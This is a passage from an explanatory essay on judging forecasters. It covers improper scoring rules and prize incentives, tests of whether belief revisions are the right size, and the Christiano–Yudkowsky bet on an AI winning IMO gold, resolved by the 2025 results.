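Forecasters can also improve their average score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 will make it worse by forecasting anything between 40% and 60% on a new question, whatever the outcome and even if she knows the exact probability. Filling in a score for skipped questions reduces this incentive, as does adding up the differences between her scores and the crowd's instead of averaging her Brier scores.

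### Questions that close early

Many questions are about whether an event will happen before a deadline, and they close as soon as it happens. Averaging the daily Brier scores can then reward dishonest forecasts, even though each score is proper.

In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. Otherwise it won't happen, and the question closes after a year. An honest forecaster says 10% for two weeks and 0% from then on. Suppose she instead says p for the first two weeks. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her entire average. If it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it, and she has a perfect score for the other fifty. Her expected score is

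0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest when p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. By saying 74% instead of the 10% she believes, she improves her expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. The effect grows as the early period becomes a smaller part of the whole. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but appear to have entered 1% as 1 in their own formula.)

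The rule isn't proper because the outcome determines how much each day counts. Sempere and Lawsen propose fixing the weights in advance by dividing by the number of days the question was due to stay open. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10%.

When a question closes early, Metaculus gives every forecaster a score of 0 from then until the planned closing date and includes those days in the average. Someone who said 90% from the start of a year-long question, and saw the event happen after five weeks, gets about 8 points instead of 85. People who were right are often disappointed by the result, and the Metaculus FAQ has an entry for users who wonder why they got so few points.

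GJ Open may still have the problem. It averages daily scores over active days, according to the version of its FAQ online in December 2025, which was last updated in August 2023. It also still closes most "before" questions once the event has happened. The site doesn't define the "possible days" in its participation rate. If those days end when the question closes, as Sempere and Lawsen assumed in 2021, their proof still applies. Schuler and colleagues' weighted average would have the same flaw if a judge counted only the days before an early close.

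It's hard to tell how much this has distorted real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They think the crowd's probability was too high at the start, which is consistent with the incentive. They don't think people did this on purpose, but suggest that forecasters may learn from past scores which forecasts score well. One question that they chose themselves can't establish that the incentive distorted the forecast, since a crowd might also overestimate the chance of a prime minister leaving office for reasons unrelated to scoring.

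The flaw also bears on the Good Judgment Project's well-known results. The project combined many people's forecasts and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremising, and it beat its competitors by wide margins. Extremising can improve forecasts, but an improper score can also reward it when it makes them worse. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's life and can't happen later. Lower scores are better, and under the daily average, reporting 75% in the first half has an expected score of 0.15, against 0.168 for the honest 60%. An ordinary Brier score would favour the honest report, with an expected score of 0.24 against 0.26. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during the tournament, that the other participants had voted against fixing it, and that the platform its superforecasters now use has a proper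 rule. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the findings about extremising was small.

Fixed weights don't help with impatience. On CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a research centre at Georgetown University, one question was whether the American government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A high forecast could be rewarded within months but penalised only after the four years were up. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" would come years later, when he probably wouldn't care.

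### Prizes for coming first

A proper score encourages honesty in people who want the best expected score, but many forecasters care more about winning. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two people competing for one prize on a single question. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it happens, so she believes she has an 80% chance of winning. They also found a real case, in which Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to forecast college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

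Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests to measure how much forecasters gain by exaggerating. In one, a forecaster who knew the exact odds faced thirty others on five numerical questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when she distorted her forecasts on two questions. In another, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful strategy for reaching the top five was to move the forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest, highly skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, whose errors were large enough to make some of them very lucky. The exact figures depend on the rivals Sempere and Lawsen invented. Luck tends to matter less with more questions, and in their simulations with numerical questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less once a contest had roughly ten questions.

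Prizes also make people less willing to share what they know. One of Metaculus' top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Other forecasters then have less evidence to use when they revise, and the crowd's forecast gets worse.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking one winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to her report won't affect whether she wins. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, the judge can start each at a 50% chance, then shift half the difference between their Brier scores to the one with the better score.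 If one says 80%, the other says 90% and the event happens, their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

Many people would dislike a prize that goes to the worse forecaster almost half the time. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1.

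In late 2023, after Sempere and Lawsen had criticised its rules, Metaculus replaced its old points with a Baseline score and a Peer score. The Peer score compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* explains that the Baseline leaderboard adds up scores over all questions, so it still favours people who forecast on many. Copying the crowd can still earn Peer points, because the crowd's forecast is better than most of its members'. Many tournament questions therefore hide the crowd's forecast at first.

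Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. It calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring the totals rewards gambling a little. If a forecaster with no other points gives up a certain 10 points for an even chance of 0 or 20, the average square of her total doubles from 100 to 200. If she already has 200 points from other questions, the same gamble raises the average square by only 0.2%, from 44,100 to 44,200. Exaggerating her forecasts also lowers her expected points, so in a long tournament it will rarely increase her expected prize.

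### Which score suits which purpose

A judge who wants to measure several of the qualities in the table should report a separate score for each, because a combined score would not show which qualities produced it.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a forecaster's whole prior about linked events | Sum of log scores, each taken just before its event | One forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the total minus infinity |
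| Keep a public forecast current | Daily average over the planned life of the question, with missing days scored as 50% | Rewards attendance as well as judgment |
| Rank people who joined at different times | Daily difference from the crowd's median score, with weights fixed in advance | A weak crowd makes everyone look good |
| Compare judgment at one moment | Score of the forecasts standing on a date announced beforehand | No reward for later revisions |
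| Find people who become accurate as evidence arrives | Daily average with more weight on later days | Undervalues early forecasts that someone had to act on |
| Compare skill across questions of different difficulty, for research | Scores standardised within each question | Encourages exaggeration if used for rewards |
| Award a single prize | Lotteries with odds based on a proper score | The best forecaster may lose, especially with few questions |

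## Testing whether the revisions were the right size

Tom went from 30% to 86% after Daniel's text, which justified a move only to 63%. His revision was easy to judge because the example specified how informative the text was. For real news, such as a minister's resignation, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. If the forecaster said in advance how she would respond, a judge can compare her revision with what she said. If she didn't, the judge can collect many of her forecast series and check whether her probabilities moved about as much as they should for someone who was learning.

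### Holding experts to their own likelihoods

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* devotes a chapter to commitments of this kind, which he called reputational bets. Before anyone knew the outcome, an expert said how confident she was in her own understanding, how likely each possible outcome was if that understanding was right, and how likely each was if the most influential rival view was right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio for each outcome. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked her again how confident she was in her view and compared the change with the one that Bayes' rule required.

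Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view that a regime is stable. She puts the chance of collapse within five years at 20% if she is right and 80% if her rivals are right. The regime collapses within that time. Since collapse was four times as likely on the rival view, her odds should fall from 4-to-1 to even, which lowers her confidence from 80% to 50%.

Most experts moved less than the prescribed amount. According to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59% as far as prescribed, and hedgehogs about 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end at 62% and a typical hedgehog at 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

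Because the method uses the expert's own likelihoods, she can't object that the judge misread the evidence. But her stated likelihoods may not express her opinion exactly, any more than Mara's 60% did. Suppose she really thought a collapse had a 30% chance on her view and a 70% chance on the rival one, but said 20% and 80% to sound decisive. If she then conditioned perfectly using her real likelihoods, she would go from 80% to 63%. That is 56% of the prescribed change, so she would look much like a typical fox. This explanation is less plausible for hedgehogs. To end at 74% after conditioning perfectly, the expert would have to have meant something like 42% and 58%, which would mean she saw little disagreement between the two views.

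An expert can also protect herself from having to revise much by giving nearly the same likelihoods under both views, but then she can't claim much credit when events go her way.

### Which excuses to accept

Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* follows experts whose conditional forecasts seemed to have failed and examines the "belief-system defenses" they used. Some of these defenses can justify a smaller revision.

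| What the expert says | When it justifies a smaller revision |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast weren't met | When the record states the condition and someone else can confirm that it failed |
| An outside shock caused it | When the shock was about equally likely on both views |
| It almost went my way | When there is independent evidence of a near miss, and a near miss was less likely on the rival view |
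| I was only wrong about the timing | Rarely, because her likelihoods were for the period in the question and already allowed for delay |
| Politics is unpredictable | Not if her likelihoods were far apart, since she could have said this by making them similar |
| Unlikely things happen | Never, because Bayes' rule already uses the probability that her view gave to the outcome |
| It was the safer mistake to make | Never as a defence of a belief, though it may justify a decision |

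Refusing the excuse that an outside shock caused the outcome can be a mistake. Suppose an expert gives a coalition government a 10% chance of falling if her theory is right and 60% if her rivals' theory is right. If she learns only that the government fell, her odds on her own theory should drop by a factor of 6. But if she also learns that it fell because several ministers died in a plane crash, her confidence should stay roughly where it was under Bayes' rule, because the two events together are about equally probable on both theories.

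The same reasoning applies when a shock works in her favour. If a crash removes the one politician who was about to bring the government down, the government's survival is only weak evidence for her theory. A judge can therefore check whether an expert discounts her lucky successes as readily as her unlucky failures. The judge can also ask someone who doesn't know which theory she holds to rate how close a near miss was, since people who need a near miss to defend their theory are likely to see one.

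Reputational bets take effort to set up, and most forecasters have never made one. For them, the judge has only the series of probabilities.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the news meant. It is based on the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

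They measure the movement of a revision from p to p′ by the squared change, (p′ − p)². They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the Brier score that a forecaster expects from honestly reporting p. The revision therefore reduces uncertainty by

p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′).

This number is negative if she becomes less certain. Subtracting it from the movement and collecting terms gives

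movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The first factor is already fixed when the forecaster reports p. The martingale property means that p′ equals p on average, so the second factor averages zero, and so does the product. This is true for each revision in a series, so the sum of the products also averages zero. Uncertainty falls to zero when the question resolves, so the expected total movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, equals p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

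Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Her forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Her initial uncertainty was ¼ × ¾, which is also 3/16. If she had missed the tosses and heard only the final result, she would have jumped from 25% to 100% a quarter of the time and to 0% otherwise, and her average movement would again be 3/16. Different evidence would change the paths but not the average movement.

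A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster revises too much only if it is very erratic. Someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has an expected movement of 0.25. The chance that her movement exceeds 5 can't be more than 5%, because a 5% chance of 5 would already account for the whole 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting the variance of movement, and to 2.07 with a more complicated proof. They think, based on simulations, that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70% and then alternates between 30% and 70% adds 0.16 to her movement with each swing, so she passes 1.31 after eight swings but needs 32 to pass 5.

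A single series can never show that someone moved too little. A rational forecaster can go from 50% to 100% in tiny steps if, at each step, she faces a small risk that her forecast will collapse and happens to avoid it. Ten equal steps would produce a movement of only 0.025. But if all of her series looked like that, she should have been taking bigger steps.

With many series, the judge can test whether the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is zero. The usual statistical approximation can fail when the data contain very many tiny revisions, which can make a rational forecaster look irrational. Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3.

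### Why tournament forecasters move too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Forecasters who moved more than their peers on one question tended to do so on other questions, which suggests a stable habit.

Other sources of probabilities came closer to the standard. A computer program's estimates of the home team's chances during baseball games moved slightly less than their uncertainty fell. Price movement for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, roughly matched uncertainty reduction once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

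Several errors can produce excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin studied four biases in a simple model where a person starts with a correct prior of 50% and receives a long series of equally informative signals. The table compares her with a Bayesian who sees the same signals.

| Bias | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Which is larger for the biased person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the prior too little weight | More | Less | Movement |
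| Overreacting to new evidence | More | More | Movement |
| Giving the prior too much weight | Less | More | Uncertainty reduction |
| Underreacting to new evidence | Less | Less | Uncertainty reduction |

The results for misweighting the prior hold only when the bias is strong enough. A judge can observe the last column, but would need to know the correct forecasts to work out the middle two. A judge who finds excess movement therefore can't tell from that alone whether the forecaster gave too little weight to her prior or too much to the new evidence.

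A forecaster with neither problem can also show excess movement if she can't read her own opinion exactly. Suppose Mara's underlying opinion follows Bayes' rule, but each number she reports is off by a random error, typically 5 percentage points. Each report then adds twice the squared error, 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, to the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction. Half of this comes from moving to a wrong number and half from moving away from it. The first report has no earlier report to move from, but its error lowers her stated uncertainty by the same amount on average. After 20 reports, the excess is 0.1. If she started near 50%, where her uncertainty was 0.25, her movement is 40% too high, twice the excess that Augenblick and Rabin found.

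The same errors hardly affect her accuracy, since a random error of 5 percentage points worsens a forecast's expected Brier score by only 0.0025. So a forecaster who reports often and imprecisely can fail the movement test badly while scoring almost as well as she could.

Noise probably explains only part of the 20% excess movement in the tournament, where the average forecaster reported about twice on each question. Two reports with a 5-point error add 0.01 to the expected movement, or 4% for someone who started near 50%. The typical error would have to be about 11 points for two reports to produce the whole 20%. But the same errors would have produced much more excess movement in the people who reported most often, so the average number of reports isn't a reliable guide to the effect of noise. Augenblick and Rabin think that modest noise and rounding have little effect, and that it may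 be better to treat errors large enough to matter as a fault the test should detect than to correct for them.

To separate the two, a judge could ask for the same forecast twice on a day without news, with enough questions in between that people don't just repeat their first answer. Any difference between the answers would be noise.

Excess movement can also come from a poor first forecast. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability to events that happen 25% of the time, and never revises until she learns the answer, has an average movement of 0.21 against an initial uncertainty of 0.09. The excess comes from her overconfident first forecasts, not from overreacting to evidence.

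Some bad forecasters pass this test. A person who says 50% to every question until it resolves always has a movement of 0.25, which equals her initial uncertainty. More generally, the factor 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%, so revisions that start there don't affect the result. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, although she clearly should have started higher. They chose a test that detects drift back towards 50% because common biases produce that pattern. A judge needs a different test of the martingale property to find someone who drifts towards a favourite answer, or who overreacts one day and corrects herself the next.

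### Testing forecasts of quantities

The movement test depends on probabilities having a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so it fails for a forecaster who reports only her best estimate of a quantity, such as next quarter's inflation rate or the year in which a technology will arrive. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of such estimates is highly likely under some possible pattern of evidence. A swing from 0.01 to 0.99 is large if the answer must be 0 or 1, but small if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. To be tested, the forecaster must also report how uncertain she is. The expected movement in her estimates should then equal the expected fall in the variance of her beliefs.

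Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, study forecasters who report a whole distribution and revise it repeatedly. They call a series of forecasts auto-calibrated if each one is the correct distribution for the outcome, given all the forecasts up to that point. This means that across all the occasions on which a forecaster has issued the same sequence of forecasts, the outcomes should follow the distribution in the latest forecast. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a series is auto-calibrated exactly when it forms a martingale once a final forecast is added that puts all its probability on the actual outcome.

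The test builds on a standard check for single forecasts. Suppose that on Monday Mara thinks Daniel is equally likely to be any number of minutes late from 0 to 40. If he is 10 minutes late, the outcome is a quarter of the way through her distribution, so its position is 0.25. Over many dinners, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her distributions are too narrow if the positions bunch up near the ends, and too wide if the positions bunch up in the middle.

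Wilkinson and Ferro test revisions with what they call "synthetic" positions, which use a later forecast in place of an outcome. The martingale property justifies this substitution. If Monday's distribution is the average of the ones Mara might hold on Friday, a number drawn at random from Friday's distribution should behave like Daniel's actual delay, given what she knew on Monday. If she narrows her forecast on Friday to between 10 and 20 minutes and the draw is 15, its position in Monday's distribution is 0.375. Across many weeks, these positions should also be evenly spread. If they bunch near the ends, either her Monday forecasts were too narrow or she overreacted to what she heard during the week.

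Wilkinson and Ferro say their method is the first to test the calibration of such a series. Augenblick and Rabin had already tested the martingale property for yes-or-no questions, though the practical version of their test relies on an approximation. In earlier work on point forecasts, the economist William Nordhaus showed that if each forecast uses all the information in the ones before it, the revisions should average zero and be uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro note that a judge can look for those patterns but can't formally test for them without further assumptions about the revisions.

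Auto-calibration requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones, but it lets the forecaster ignore any other evidence she has. A person who sees the first coin land heads and keeps her forecast of two heads at 25% can be auto-calibrated, as long as she ignores that toss every time. The judge also needs an accuracy score to see that she is ignoring evidence.

### Small steps and weak evidence

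Atanasov and colleagues linked accuracy in the tournament with frequent, small revisions. They measured how many different forecasts a person entered on a question, how large the changes were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. For example, someone who enters 25%, re-enters it, then moves to 45% and later to 9% has made changes of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large revisions.

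Forecasters who made frequent revisions knew more, scored higher on open-mindedness and looked at more information. Those who made small revisions scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Training in probability made forecasters more accurate, partly because it led them to make smaller revisions.

A forecaster won't necessarily become accurate by halving her revisions. People who made small revisions had started nearer the right answer, so they had less to correct. If Tom had started with a bad prior, a small revision would have left him with a bad forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, say that such correlations are mainly useful to organisers who want to identify good forecasters, and less so to forecasters who want to improve. Revision habits are most helpful for judging skill when questions won't resolve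 for years. Where results are available, past accuracy is generally a better guide.

The right size for a revision depends on how strong the evidence is, and people seem to misjudge this consistently. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants began with two equally likely possibilities and received a signal of known reliability. If the signal was right 80% of the time, the correct belief under Bayes' rule was an 80% chance that the possibility it favored was true. In the simplest version, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths.

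When the signal was right less than 60% of the time, participants moved too far. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. From about 67% upwards, they didn't move far enough. The researchers estimate that people switch from one error to the other at a reliability of 64%. Their model assumes that people perceive strength only roughly, which pulls their impressions towards the middle. If s is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average person acts as if it were

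0.88 × s^0.76.

The formula gives an effective ratio of about 3.1 for Daniel's text, which had a likelihood ratio of 4. An average person starting from Mara's 60% would therefore go to 82% instead of 86%. For a faint clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the effective ratio is 1.16, so the same person would go to 63.5% instead of 62.3%. Each overreaction to a faint clue is tiny, but a forecaster who follows the news may see such a clue every day.

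Earlier laboratory research had missed the overreaction because experiments rarely tested weak signals. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 similar experimental treatments, none of which used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. The survey concluded that people mostly infer too little.

The researchers also tested whether the pattern holds when money is at stake, using sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe the strength of the news directly, so they used the time left until the outcome instead. Today's news usually reveals little about where share prices will be in three months but a lot about where they will be tomorrow. In both markets, prices moved too much early on and too little near the end, relative to the fall in uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because option prices also reflect how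 much investors dislike risk.

The finding helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Tetlock's experts revised their beliefs too little after the outcome of a bet they had described as decisive, while tournament forecasters revised theirs too much in response to mostly minor news. The difference could also arise because the experts had reputations to protect and the forecasters' reports contained noise. But the finding suggests that a judge should sort revisions by the strength of the evidence before averaging them, because a forecaster who overreacts to gossip and underreacts to election results could otherwise appear to revise by the right amount.

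### When a forecast should drift

Forecasts on public sites often move in the same direction for weeks, for example from 10% to 9% to 8%. Lewis shows in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that such a pattern can be rational. The martingale property restricts only the average of a forecaster's future probabilities, so a rise needn't be as likely as a fall. Many people mistake the pattern for slow thinking because they believe a rational forecaster who expects to be at 8% soon should go there now.

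Deadlines produce the clearest examples. Suppose a president has a 1% chance of dying in any month, and a question asks whether he will die within a year. The correct forecast starts at 11.4%. If he survives the first month, it falls to 10.5%, and it keeps falling each month he lives. At the start, there is a 99% chance that next month's forecast will be 10.5% and a 1% chance that it will be 100%, so its expected value is 11.4%, the same as the current forecast. A forecaster who went to zero because the forecast would probably fall would be badly wrong about one such question in nine.

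The sample has to include the questions that ended early with a death. A judge who looked just at the questions still open would see only declining forecasts and might conclude that the forecaster updated too slowly.

Lewis argues that drift is normal even without a deadline. In January 2022, the crowd on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him more often than not, because she thought he would probably win. She might go up to 63% after good news and down to 54% after bad news. If good news has a two-in-three chance, her forecast will usually rise, but the average of the possible forecasts is still 60%. This reason for expecting a particular direction disappears only at 50%.

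To find forecasters who really are sluggish, Lewis recommends comparing the calibration of their first forecasts with that of their later ones. Suppose that events a forecaster initially puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, but events that reach 80% only after several revisions happen 90% of the time. Her later forecasts are too timid, which suggests that she isn't moving far enough. This comparison requires a long record across many questions. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and overreaction to recent news, which fits the excess movement in the tournament.

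For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't get credit just because the crowd later moved towards her. Suppose the crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and she gives each one 99%. Nine happen, and in those nine cases the crowd's forecast rises towards hers before the outcome is known. Her average Brier score is still 0.098, worse than the 0.090 for the crowd's original forecasts.

Lewis's defence allows the direction of a revision to be predictable, but not the average revision. *Martingale Score*, a 2025 study by He, Qiu and colleagues, found that language models' average revisions were predictable. On forecasting questions among others, a model's current belief predicted how that belief would change after further reasoning, and models that leaned towards an answer tended to end up leaning further. If more reasoning reliably raises a model's 70% forecasts, those forecasts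 should have been higher to begin with. Tournament forecasters have the opposite tendency, since their excess movement amounts to a drift back towards 50%.

Dorst argues that someone who is unsure what her evidence supports can rationally revise her beliefs in a direction that is predictable on average. In his example, a person sees a string of letters with gaps and has to judge whether any word fits. Suppose half of the strings can be completed, and she finds the word in half of those. If she finds a word, she is certain. If she doesn't, conditioning on her failure would take her from 50% to 33%. But the string may look like a word she ought to recognise, and she can't tell how seriously to take that impression. If she settles on 45% instead, her average forecast after looking is 59%, so anyone who knew this could have predicted that looking would raise her confidence on average.

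A critic can reply that she failed to condition on the fact that she had looked and found nothing. The drift could also cost her money, because a bookmaker could buy tickets from her for 50 cents each that pay a dollar if a word exists, then sell them back at prices she later considers fair. She would lose about 9 cents per ticket on average.

Dorst argues in her defence that she is still better off for having looked. Her expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.177, so she has good reason to trust her later opinion over her earlier one, despite the drift. Perfect conditioning would have lowered it to 0.167, but she would need to know how often she misses words like this one. The defence is therefore strongest when the evidence is unfamiliar, and it weakens with practice. Once she learns from her record that a word exists in only a third of the cases where she says 45%, she can start saying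 33%.

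## Comparing rival forecasters after a surprising event

Suppose Priya heard Mara give Daniel a 60% chance of being on time and heard Tom give him 30%, and has no idea which of them to believe. When Daniel arrives by seven, she should trust Mara more than before, and Bayes' rule determines how much more. The two hypotheses are that Mara's way of forecasting is right and that Tom's is, and the evidence is what happened:

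new odds on Mara = old odds × (Mara's probability for what happened / Tom's probability for it).

Priya started at even odds, so she moves to 2 to 1 in Mara's favour. If Daniel had been late, the ratio would have been 40/70, and she would have moved to 7 to 4 in Tom's favour.

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log scores. It measures in bits how much credit one forecaster gains over the other, and each bit doubles the odds in that forecaster's favor. Mara gains 1 bit if Daniel is on time, and Tom gains 0.81 bits if Daniel is late.

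Priya can use the odds to weight the two forecasts. At even odds, she would average Mara's 60% and Tom's 30% to get 45%. At 2 to 1 in Mara's favor, she would say 50% the next time they give those numbers. One evening can also move her the wrong way, as it did here, since Tom's 30% was closer to the 35% that the diary supported.

### The Olympiad exchange

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, were arguing about how AI would develop and looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days, and roughly the top 8% win gold. Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave a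 probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

If an AI wins gold, the ratio of their probabilities is 16/8 = 2, so Yudkowsky gains 1 bit. If none does, the ratio is 92/84 = 1.095, so Christiano gains 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky's possible gain is larger because both men thought a gold unlikely, and Christiano was only slightly more confident than Yudkowsky that no AI would win one. Based on his own probabilities, each man had a small expected gain, 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.04 for Christiano.

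One commenter on the post pointed out that the same factor of 2 would result if the two men bet their reputations. Suppose each starts with 1,000 points of credit, the odds correspond to a 12% chance, and each uses Kelly betting, which means staking the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of his credit. Christiano then stakes 333 points against Yudkowsky's 45. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 points and Christiano has 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. Without a gold, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky has 955.

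A judge can't score "at least 16%" as it stands. If an AI had won gold, Yudkowsky could have said he meant 30% and gained 1.9 bits. If four years had passed without a gold, he could have said he meant exactly 16%. Christiano urged him to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit, because he would then lose more if no AI won. At 30%, he would have lost 0.39 bits in that case instead of 0.13. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

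### Which event the two men forecast

The ratio makes sense only if both probabilities are for the same event. Christiano's probability was for an AI built before one of the contests winning gold at it, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI on the Olympiad. Yudkowsky first gave his 16% for the Grand Challenge itself. He then saw that it required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest, called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and said he would stand by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

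An AI that first reached this level in November 2025 would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Christiano later wrote on the page of a play-money prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would have said about 10% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against 10%, Yudkowsky's 16% earns 0.68 bits for a gold instead of 1. Christiano's stricter wording would also give 0.68 bits if Yudkowsky had lowered his forecast proportionally, to 12.8%, but nobody asked him for a forecast under that wording.

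Traders had a stake in the wording, and they disagreed about it too. One argued that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that such a model wouldn't have been built before the 2024 contest. Christiano told the traders that by then he would judge only by the 2025 contest. On the same market's page, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled "from our own viewpoints".

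Before that contest, Christiano listed the conditions under which he would concede. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and take no more than 4.5 hours over each day's problems. It had to reach the gold threshold on fully solved problems alone. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report only the one that won, though a hundred companies could each make an attempt. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would also assume that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there was some sign of it or the attempt came more than a week after the contest.

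### What happened in July 2025

Students sat the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Wei said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. He also said that three former IMO medallists, rather than the IMO, graded its proofs and had to agree on every score.

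Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model on 21 July. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the model solved five problems within the time limit and that IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The IMO checked only the answers and didn't validate the system or how Google ran it.

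Both companies scored 35 with five complete solutions worth 7 points each, so neither needed partial credit, and both announced their results within Christiano's one-week window. Christiano had to rely on the companies for his other conditions, such as not picking the best of many runs. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned that students might go from bronze to gold if their team leader could submit only the best of six attempts, or withdraw silently after a bad day. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

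The same results give different answers to differently worded questions.

| Question | Answer after July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Did an AI built before the contest reach gold within the time limit? | Yes, if the companies described their systems accurately |
| Did the capability exist by the end of 2025? | Yes |
| Did an open-source AI released before the first day reach gold? | No |
| Did an AI that some outsiders could already use reach gold? | No |
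| Did an AI solve the hardest problem under contest conditions? | No |

The fourth question had its own market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), whose creator settled it as "no" on 29 July. If Yudkowsky hadn't objected to the open-source condition, Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits from the same July results instead of losing 1 bit.

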